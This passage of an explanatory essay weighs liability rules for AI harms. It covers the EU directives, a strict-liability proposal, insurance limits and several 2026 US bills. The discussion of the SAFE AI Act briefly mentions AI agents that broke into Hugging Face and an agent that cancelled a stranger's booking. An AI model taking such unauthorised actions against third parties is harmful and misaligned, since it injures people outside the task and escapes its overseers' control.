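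Contract terms matter most for the original €1,800, because the Directive doesn't cover that loss. Providers' terms in 2023 disclaimed accuracy and excluded most kinds of damage, in some cases even foreseeable damage. If such a clause is valid, it doesn't matter how predictable the error was. The woman has no contract with the provider, so the exclusion mainly affects what the firm could recover from the provider after compensating her. Her claim may depend on the chatbot's terms of use and on national consumer law.

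### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume that a company's breach of a duty of care had led to the system's harmful output. National law would still have decided which losses counted, so in some countries the woman could have claimed her €1,800. But she would have had to show that someone had breached a duty, which is the main obstacle when nobody foresaw the error.

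The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault claims therefore still depend on each country's own rules.

### The case for strict liability

In her 2023 position paper for the Future of Life Institute, Fernandez argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive was too weak for general-purpose systems. She wanted strict liability for those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Her summary of the paper, *FLI AI Liability Directive* (2023), recommends letting providers of narrower high-risk systems escape liability if they can prove they took enough care.

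She gives three main reasons. Victims can't get the evidence they need to prove fault. Courts can't tell how much care is enough, because there is no agreed standard for a safe general-purpose system and even specialists struggle to explain its outputs. And providers use disclaimers to push the cost onto smaller firms.

The first and third reasons would apply even to a predictable model if its provider were secretive. The second reason relies most on unpredictability and is the strongest, because a court can't compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm if nobody can estimate that harm. This reason holds even if larger models are no less predictable than smaller ones.

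One of her recommendations could backfire. She wants courts to consider what each company knew about the risk when they divide damages between companies, using the provider's own documentation as evidence. A provider that investigated its model and published a long list of dangers could then pay more than one that never investigated.

### Cost, insurance and small developers

Strict liability raises the price of a model for everyone. If one answer in a million causes €20,000 of harm, the provider has to recover two cents per answer, even from users whose requests carry little risk. Supporters can reply that the harm costs two cents per answer under any rule, and that fault rules leave the injured to pay it. But a provider that pays for all the harm and earns only part of the benefit may withdraw useful services. Fernandez considers some reduction in services desirable, because strict liability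 discourages activities that stay dangerous even when companies take care.

Insurance can spread the cost, but insurers need to estimate future claims. If their estimates were only as accurate as the forecasts of rare responses in Jones and colleagues' study, an insurer that predicted an annual loss of €100,000 could easily face one anywhere from €10,000 to €1 million. It would charge extra for that uncertainty or refuse to cover the risk.

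The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from July, applies strict liability to catastrophic harm by the most advanced models. It argues that such harm could be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. It could also exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. Even strict liability therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster, a weakness that duties applying before any harm occurs don't have.

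A single claim could bankrupt a small developer. That risk may keep careful companies out of the market while doing little to deter reckless ones with nothing to lose. The NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, asks in *Liability rules and standards* how liability rules can avoid stifling research and innovation. Putting strict liability only on the largest providers would spare small developers, but anyone harmed by a small developer's model would then have to prove fault.

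Fernandez expects strict liability to help small firms that build on other companies' models, because the providers would share the cost. But under her scheme, a victim could recover the full amount from any company in the chain. A small firm that had to pay it all would benefit only if it could recover the provider's share from the provider.

### The SAFE AI Act and other American proposals

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that act on their own, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The Institute for Law & AI has warned US senators that AI could lead liability law to penalise the wrong actors and leave victims without compensation.

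Some proposals still base liability on foresight. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent *foreseeable* harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A developer could defend itself by showing that nobody could have expected what its model did. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design and for failing to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The bill also has a section on "unconscionable" limits to liability.

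Other proposals respond more directly to the incidents of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

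The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in making a model's unexpected behavior a reason for liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act's discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer who said it had not intended an action would therefore help the claimant's case.

The clause fits the benefits chatbot much less well than the agent that cancelled a stranger's fitness-class booking or the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The woman who used the chatbot may not count as a third party, and a wrong answer is hardly an action against her. Much will also depend on whose intention counts. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not.

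The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. The discussion draft was public by 4 December, but Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
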